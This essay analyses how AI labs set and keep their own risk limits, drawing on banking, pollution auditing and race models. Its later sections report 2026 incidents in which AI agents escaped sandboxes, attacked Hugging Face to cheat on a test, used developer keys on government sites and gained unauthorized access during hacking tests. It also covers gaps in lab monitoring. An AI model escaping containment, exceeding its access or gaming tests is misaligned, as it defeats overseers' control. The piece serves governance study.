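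AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study a model without releasing it, and they get better at this over time, but no lab can fully predict what millions of users will try.

A delay between injury and symptoms weakens Gans's argument, even for harms that labs can discover only through use. Suppose a flaw injures one user in a thousand each month, and symptoms take 18 months to appear. If the lab releases the model to a million people, it learns of the flaw after 18 months, when about 18,000 people have been injured. If it starts with a trial of 1,000 people, it can expect the first injury after about a month and the first symptoms 18 months after that. The trial therefore reveals the flaw only about a month later than the full release would, with about 20 people injured instead of 18,000.

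In a 2024 guest feature for Business and Finance, Gans favoured small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build a regulatory policy around such trials. The regulator decides whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must first test it in a restricted setting, and uses the test results to approve the system or withdraw it. In their model this policy achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they expect.

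Small trials are much less useful for rare harms. By the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 users comes to harm, the trial rules out only harms that affect more than about 3 users in 1,000. Such a trial could show that a model often gives bad medical advice, but it would almost certainly miss a model that helps one user in ten million start an epidemic. Releasing the model to everyone would eventually reveal that danger, but only once an epidemic had started, and withdrawing the model would not reverse it.

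People can learn about such dangers from near misses like the attack on Hugging Face, which do less harm. These near misses support Gans's view that some harms become visible only when a system acts in the world. But that attack happened during development, so it gives labs no reason to release their models to customers sooner.

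## How firms set, measure and keep their own risk limits

Honest errors in a risk estimate can be too high or too low, but a lab that profits from speed has a reason to underestimate. Suppose the imaginary lab reports half the true risk of each release. Its 1% limit seems to allow 3.16 releases a year instead of 2.24. At 3.16 releases, the true risk is 2%, but the lab reports 1%.

If a lab reports a fraction k of its true risk and goes as fast as its limit L seems to allow, then:

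true risk = L / k

This can happen without anyone at the lab lying, because four judgement calls that each lower the estimate by 16% together halve it.

The damage depends on the rule the lab follows:

| Rule | Releases and true risk with an honest estimate | Releases and true risk with the estimate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% limit on risk | 2.24 a year, 1% | 3.16 a year, 2% |
| No limit, with harm priced at 100 releases | 2.5 a year, 1.25% | 5 a year, 5% |
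| At most two releases a year | 2 a year, 0.8% | 2 a year, 0.8% |

Bias in risk estimates does the most harm when a lab weighs speed against risk, because no ceiling limits the lab once it believes its releases are safer. Bias does no harm under a fixed pace, although a lab could still use a low risk estimate to argue for a faster one.

### An honest report of a convenient test

A lab that chooses its own test can influence the decision without misreporting anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% after a perfect one.

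The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It implicates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts everyone implicated. The judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still can't do better by ignoring it.

The same reasoning applies to a lab that needs a regulator's approval. Suppose 3% of new models are dangerous, and the regulator approves a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is at most 1%. Without a test, the regulator approves nothing. The best test for the lab passes every safe model and the largest share q of dangerous ones that the rule allows:

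0.03q / (0.97 + 0.03q) = 0.01, so q ≈ 0.33

Suppose that out of 10,000 models, 9,700 are safe and 300 are dangerous. The test passes 9,798 models, or 98%, including 98 of the dangerous ones, about a third. The lab has reported every result truthfully. The test would look rather good, since it never fails a safe model and catches 202 dangerous ones.

A perfect test would pass 9,700 models. The lab's convenient test therefore gets it only about 1% more approvals, but it passes 98 dangerous models that a perfect test would reject. If better tests exist and don't cost much more, a lab gives up little by letting someone else choose the test. A stricter rule also helps. If the regulator approved only models with at most a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, even the test that got the lab the most approvals could pass only about 3% of the dangerous ones.

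Real labs can't design a test this precisely, because they don't know in advance which models are dangerous. But they can give a model too little time, too few attempts or poor tools, so that some dangerous models score below the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the judge knows how common guilt is and how often the investigation errs. Nobody has those figures for AI, so a regulator who overrated a lab's test could approve models that carry far more than a 1% risk.

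Blau's dilemma gave some labs a reason to avoid testing. A lab that must run a test to get approval may instead want a test that misses a third of the dangerous models.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Regulators often require firms to hire outside auditors, who then depend for their income on the firms they are supposed to check. In a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing this arrangement would make auditors report more honestly (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

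Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to commission an audit every year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

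The study covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers chose about half at random for a new arrangement, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
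- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors beforehand that rechecks were possible. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

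| | Auditors' readings | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors put only 7% of plants above the limit for particles. The rechecks put 59% above it.

Readings just below a limit can come from honest compliance as well as cheating. A plant that cleans up only as much as the law requires would end up there, and so would a lab that goes as fast as its safety limit allows. Duflo and colleagues rejected this explanation because the independent readings didn't cluster below the limit. If an AI lab reported a risk of 0.99% against a 1% limit, it could have applied the policy faithfully or made up the number, and someone else would have to measure the risk to find out which.

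Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new one applied, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not just from better auditors.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases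 where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The researchers also warned that the results might weaken over time if the engineers doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

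An AI evaluator that relies on a lab for income and access to its models has the same conflict of interest, and the same reason to build a reputation for leniency. The remedy is harder to copy. Random assignment would help less because few organizations can evaluate the most capable AI models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. A second team can rerun a test of what a model can do, much as the engineers repeated a reading from a chimney, but it can't check the probability of catastrophe this way because no instrument measures it.

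### From a bank's board to its trading desks

Banks limit their own risk in a more elaborate way. The board states the bank's risk appetite, which is how much risk it is willing to take overall. Executives turn this into limits for the whole bank, then for each business and each trading desk. Many of these limits cap daily value at risk (VaR).

At JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, the chief executive and the chief risk officer set the bank-wide limits and regularly discussed them with a board committee. The head of each business worked out its limits with its own risk staff and consulted the chief risk officer. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank's written policy required a business that exceeded a major limit to start reducing its risk immediately, unless the people responsible for the limit approved an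 exception. For a limit on a single business, the approvers included the head of that business.

Banks can also check their estimates against their actual losses. If a desk has a 95% daily VaR of $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 20, or 12 to 13 days a year. If it loses more than that on 40 days in a year, its model understates the risk.

### The London Whale

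JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank didn't need elsewhere. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Their trades were large enough to disturb the market, and the press called the unknown trader behind them the London Whale.

On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over for four days. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, each replied "I approve" to an email asking them to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to the email, a new model, due for approval within days, would cut the office's VaR by 44%.

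The new model halved the office's VaR for 27 January, from $132 million to $66 million. The bank kept the office's limit at $95 million, despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million when the model changed. This gave the traders room to buy more, and the face value of their net positions grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. On 6 April the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, well within the limit, whereas the old one would have put it at $192 million, about twice the limit.

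That is almost exactly what happens to the imaginary lab when it halves its estimate and keeps its 1% limit.

The analysts who proposed the new model believed the old one overstated the risk, and the bank denied changing models to let its traders take more risk. A bank should replace a model that is too cautious, but these traders pressed for approval while they were over their limit, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that the reviewers had asked why the estimate fell so far. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but it did little testing of this one. The model's designer entered data into spreadsheets by hand, and the calculations contained errors that lowered the risk estimate. The bank went back to the old model in May.

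VaR was one of five measures the office used to control its trading. Between January and April, the office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times. By mid-April it had exceeded one limit, on its sensitivity to changes in the price of credit, by more than 1,000%. In late February a separate model estimated the worst loss in a year of severe market stress at $6.3 billion. A risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but the trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

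The bank had the measurements it needed, but nobody acted on them in time. The office had no chief risk officer in 2011, and its most senior risk official told Senate investigators that enforcing the limits wasn't his job. Dimon told them that a breach was supposed to start a conversation about the risk, not automatically freeze trading. The office's head ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, after they had built up most of the positions. The federal banking regulator received routine reports of the breaches and notice of the new model, but asked no questions until newspapers wrote about the trades.

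An AI lab could get past a limit in the same way, by replacing the test a model must pass before release. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this if the board approved. Replacing a test is reasonable if the old one was wrong, but JPMorgan's traders also thought their old model was wrong. A lab could guard against this by running both tests on its next few models and obeying the stricter one. The Senate subcommittee similarly recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk.

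JPMorgan's losses exposed the faulty model within about four months. But if a lab replaced a sound estimate of catastrophic risk with one half as high, it might see no sign of the error for years.

### Banks with more to gain report less risk

Investigators wrote about the London Whale because it went badly wrong, so the case can't show how common such behaviour is. Studies of many banks are better evidence of that. Regulators make banks hold equity capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and require more of it for riskier assets. Large banks can use their own models to measure that risk, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital.

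*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' reported trading risk with their later losses. If a bank estimates its risk honestly, its losses should exceed its reported value-at-risk (VaR) about as often as its model predicts, however much capital it has. But when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its VaR substantially more often in the next quarter. An early draft (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2014) found that this happened three times as often after equity fell by one standard deviation.

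The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and in periods when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most needed reliable estimates. Begley and colleagues tested whether struggling banks under-reported deliberately or just had bad luck or poor models. They used a feature of the international Basel rules that makes the benefit of under-reporting jump at a certain point, and the pattern there supported the view that banks were trying to save capital.

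Bank lending shows the same bias. Germany introduced model-based capital rules in stages, so *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under the new rules with loans under the old ones. It found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. The working-paper version put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default, 2.5% to 3% would do so. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often than other loans, yet the models rated them as less risky. They also carried higher interest rates, so the banks seem to have charged customers for risk that their models left out.

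Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loan, so they didn't have to wait for losses. Several banks often lend to one company together, as a syndicate, and each makes its own estimate of the risk. Within these syndicates, banks with less capital reported lower risk.

In these studies, a binding limit gives banks a motive to underestimate their risk, and a bank short of capital gains the most from a low estimate. Similarly, the AI lab with the tightest limit has the highest shadow price, meaning it would gain the most from a slightly looser limit. The motive therefore probably carries over to AI labs. The usual method of catching biased estimates doesn't, because it requires a long record of trading losses or loan defaults, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

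The syndicate method could work, though. Several labs and outside evaluators could estimate the danger of the same model without knowing each other's answers. If the lab that wanted to release it consistently gave the lowest figure, regulators would have evidence of bias before anything went wrong. The comparison wouldn't reveal a danger that all of them had missed.

In their research review *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital relative to its total assets, however safe it believes those assets are. A cap on a lab's pace is similar, since a low risk estimate doesn't loosen it either. Both rules are also crude. A bank can satisfy a leverage ratio while holding mostly risky loans, and a lab can keep to a limit of two releases a year even if both are dangerous.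 Banking regulators use leverage ratios together with risk-based rules, and a lab could likewise have both a limit on risk and a maximum pace.

### When limits hold

Self-imposed limits sometimes work. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on how strong and independent their risk-management staff were. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a smaller risk of extreme losses during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

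In their working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed bank holding companies and found a similar pattern after allowing for lasting differences between banks. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises simply because cautious banks hire more risk managers. It doesn't rule this out, because the study was not an experiment, unlike the Gujarat one, and a bank might become more cautious and strengthen its risk staff at the same time.

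A risk committee alone doesn't seem to be enough. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that creating a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that such a committee can still be valuable, because its job need not be to lower risk. Both can be true if what matters is whether risk staff can resist the people who want to take the risk. JPMorgan had a risk committee on its board and another in its Chief Investment Office, but the second met only three times in 2011, and hardly anyone from outside the office attended.

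The best-supported feature is independent measurement. False reports in Gujarat fell sharply once auditors no longer depended on the plants. At JPMorgan, the man who designed the new model also ran it, and he worked for the office whose risk it measured. But Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants auditors had to measure and how, and AI has few such standards. If an independent team runs a test that the lab designed, this prevents false reporting, but the lab could still choose a test that misses a third of the dangerous models, so the team would have to choose the test as well.

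Random checks work best when there are many results to check. If inspectors recheck a random fifth of all plants, an auditor who invents the readings at 15 plants has about a 96% chance of being caught at least once. A lab that makes two releases a year and falsifies its results for both would have only a 36% chance. If inspectors instead reran a random fifth of the individual tests behind every release, a lab that had altered ten of them would have an 89% chance of being caught. When the chance of being caught is 20%, a fine of more than five times the gain from cheating deters a firm that cares only about money.

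Pay is harder to arrange. The Gujarat scheme could reward accuracy because it had the engineers' readings to compare against. A regulator can't pay an AI evaluator for correctly estimating a 1% chance of catastrophe, because a year without one would fit an estimate of 0.1% or 10% almost as well. It could pay for accuracy on questions it can settle, such as whether another team will get the model to complete a dangerous task or how often users will get round a safeguard. Evaluators who did well on those questions might still be poor judges of catastrophe, but they would have no financial reason to overlook danger they expected to find. The regulator or a common fund could pay their basic fees.

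Someone must also have the authority to stop work when a limit is breached. The plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution where accurate readings were likely to lead to serious penalties. At JPMorgan the readings were alarming, but the risk staff didn't believe they had the authority to make traders sell, and the office's head could approve exceptions to its own VaR limit. A lab would need a risk officer who can halt a training run or a release, and whom the head of research can't overrule or dismiss.

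That officer would have a harder job than one at a bank. Everyone would see the time and revenue lost to a halt, but there would be no evidence of a catastrophe it prevented. After several halts, colleagues might think the officer was merely obstructive, and the officer would have no record of losses to prove them wrong. The lab would therefore have to decide in advance which test results require a halt, and give someone outside the company the power to enforce the halt.

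## What AI labs did when their limits came near

Several AI labs came near their own limits in 2025 and 2026, and each time the lab itself judged whether it had reached them. A lab kept a limit if it followed its written rule, reinterpreted it if it read the unchanged wording in a way that let work continue, and rewrote it if it changed the wording. In other cases the limit was absent, because no written rule covered what had gone wrong.

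### OpenAI's rules in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models for dangerous abilities, instead of the months they once had. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its framework required tests before release but set no minimum length for them. Shorter testing still weakens the existing limits. For example, if a lab cuts a test from 300 trials to 30, a clean result rules out only a risk above about 10%, instead of 1%.

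The same month, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In the process OpenAI described, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Top executives then accept or reject the recommendation under the oversight of a board committee, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

OpenAI also rewrote its limits so that it may loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

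Under a clause like this, the imaginary lab could raise its limit from 1% to almost 4% once a rival was running a 4% risk. Two labs with the same clause couldn't keep loosening their limits in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But one careless lab without such a clause could allow all the others to loosen their limits.

### The Hugging Face attack

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped staff from using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests.

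News of the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, broke at about the same time. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent left its sandbox without the company's knowledge and joined other agents in attacking Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

The written limit did not apply here either. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for a model that reached Critical. OpenAI first gave that rating to Astra, a later model that took no part in the attack. OpenAI could therefore test the models behind the attacking agents internally without meeting the Critical standard.

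OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar gap in the company's monitoring. The monitoring concentrated on use by OpenAI's own staff and on the largest runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI had considered this the riskiest work, so it didn't monitor all the other runs in which a model could use tools.

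After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The clearest test of a limit set in advance came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a goal.

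OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It told the newsletter Sources, which Dupré cites, that it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

The company described "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a lab with a fixed supply of chips monitored everything at that rate, it could do about a sixth less work.

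OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model had broken out of a well-defended browser and run commands on the host computer. In the same post, published 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and that it could release Astra.

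OpenAI kept this limit. It began slowing down before it had concluded that Astra was Critical, earlier than the framework required, and it didn't rely on the clause about rivals. A strict reader could still object that the framework says to halt development at Critical, while OpenAI continued smaller Astra runs under tighter controls.

The weak point was the judgement that the safeguards were good enough. In one set of tests that used tricks to get past its training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other filters to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into nearby systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI didn't say how many runs it did, so outsiders can't calculate how high Astra's true rate could still be.

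While part of this work was still on hold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. Like JPMorgan's traders with their risk model, OpenAI was rewriting a limit while it was slowing the company down. Unlike the traders' changes, OpenAI's announced changes made the limit stricter by adding requirements for training, where the old rules had been thin.

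### The September pause and the move to safety cases

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run, one of its models escaped again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

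The public learned that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites that summer. In one case, agents used developer keys to reach Department of Education data, though the data they gathered was already public. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

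No written threshold triggered OpenAI's September pause, and the condition for ending it did not specify a test result, so there was no defined limit. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position. The company also dropped a planned release in late September, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". Altman's own condition for training and deployment was stricter because it required a credible safety case.

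By November OpenAI had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and was using its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. It also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. A new central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This made the stop itself faster, but someone still had to notice the problem and give the order. Under the August rules, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm.

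These changes rewrote OpenAI's limits in a stricter direction. OpenAI still decides whether its own documents are convincing.

### How Anthropic loosened its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, it withdrew its commitment to pause alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In place of the earlier commitment, it promised regular public risk reports, some of which would be reviewed by outsiders.

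Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors went ahead. That may be true, but competitors were also going ahead in 2023, when Anthropic set its requirements. Anthropic had expected those requirements to slow it down eventually, and it rewrote the most demanding one as its models became capable enough for that requirement to matter.

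Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes to the policy. METR, the outside evaluator, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on the models and progress it expected, not on what it had observed from its current models.

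The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration, so Anthropic could rely on either. The choice matters because an expected acceleration leaves time to prepare, whereas METR's evidence was about one that had already happened. "Reinterpreted" describes this episode best, because Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold but denied that the acceleration had already happened, which would have meant it was late.

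Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage in training a model, by at least six weeks. Again, there was no written limit, and the company chose the length of the delay itself.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. After the fourth came to light in August, it searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

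Anthropic responded with searches and disclosure instead of a general pause. It told Axios in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. This was less reassuring than it sounded, because Anthropic had already disclosed its first three cases on 30 July. The models in those cases had been running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is usual in hacking tests.

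### Google DeepMind's alert level

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level that calls for stronger safeguards. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the level itself. Google tested more often, sped up its work on safeguards and released the model. The alert came early enough that Google could stay within its limit and keep releasing models while it worked on safeguards.

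METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments by many developers to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. But Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies had therefore tied their limits to their rivals' behaviour in some way.

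### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was probably low in July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they relied less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

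A risk can therefore stay under a limit even when the limit and the safeguards do little to keep it there. In the running example, the equivalent is a lab that makes only two releases a year because it lacks the computing power for more. If the models become more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing no longer holds.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They worked only from the company's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

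METR had much better access for the second review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought Anthropic had understated how much its progress had accelerated.

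METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers as a check, it got a figure of 1.4. It suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

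*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was giving her own interpretation, not speaking for METR.

Outsiders can't check the central estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

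Partway through METR's review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, so it avoided the main conflict of interest that the auditors in Gujarat had. It still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could later lose access if it criticized redactions.

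### What embedded evaluators can see and stop

In September Altman promised, as Amodei had, to give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI announced four pilot projects and described them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Length of pilot | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six staff | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
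| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| METR | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitoring |
| Goodfire | Not stated | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the project, the assessors may get unfinished models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders can't see. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, which makes it harder for OpenAI to steer it towards a convenient test.

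The assessors still have less access than an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI said the assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

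Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these restrictions publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff's work.

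The powers the assessors have described let them inspect, advise and publish, but not stop anything, so the decision stays with OpenAI. Publication may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but a report published after a four-month pilot can't halt a training run that ended in the second month.

### How rivals move a limit

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure from rivals in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

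A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can just overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and expects to get about that much. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses:

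s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.1 or less, the leader can be completely safe without the other team wanting to overtake.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

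| What teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Nothing about capabilities | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 1 | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. Disaster is also more likely when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is in a close race cuts back on safety to stay ahead. The danger is smaller when μ is large, meaning that skill matters more than taking risks.

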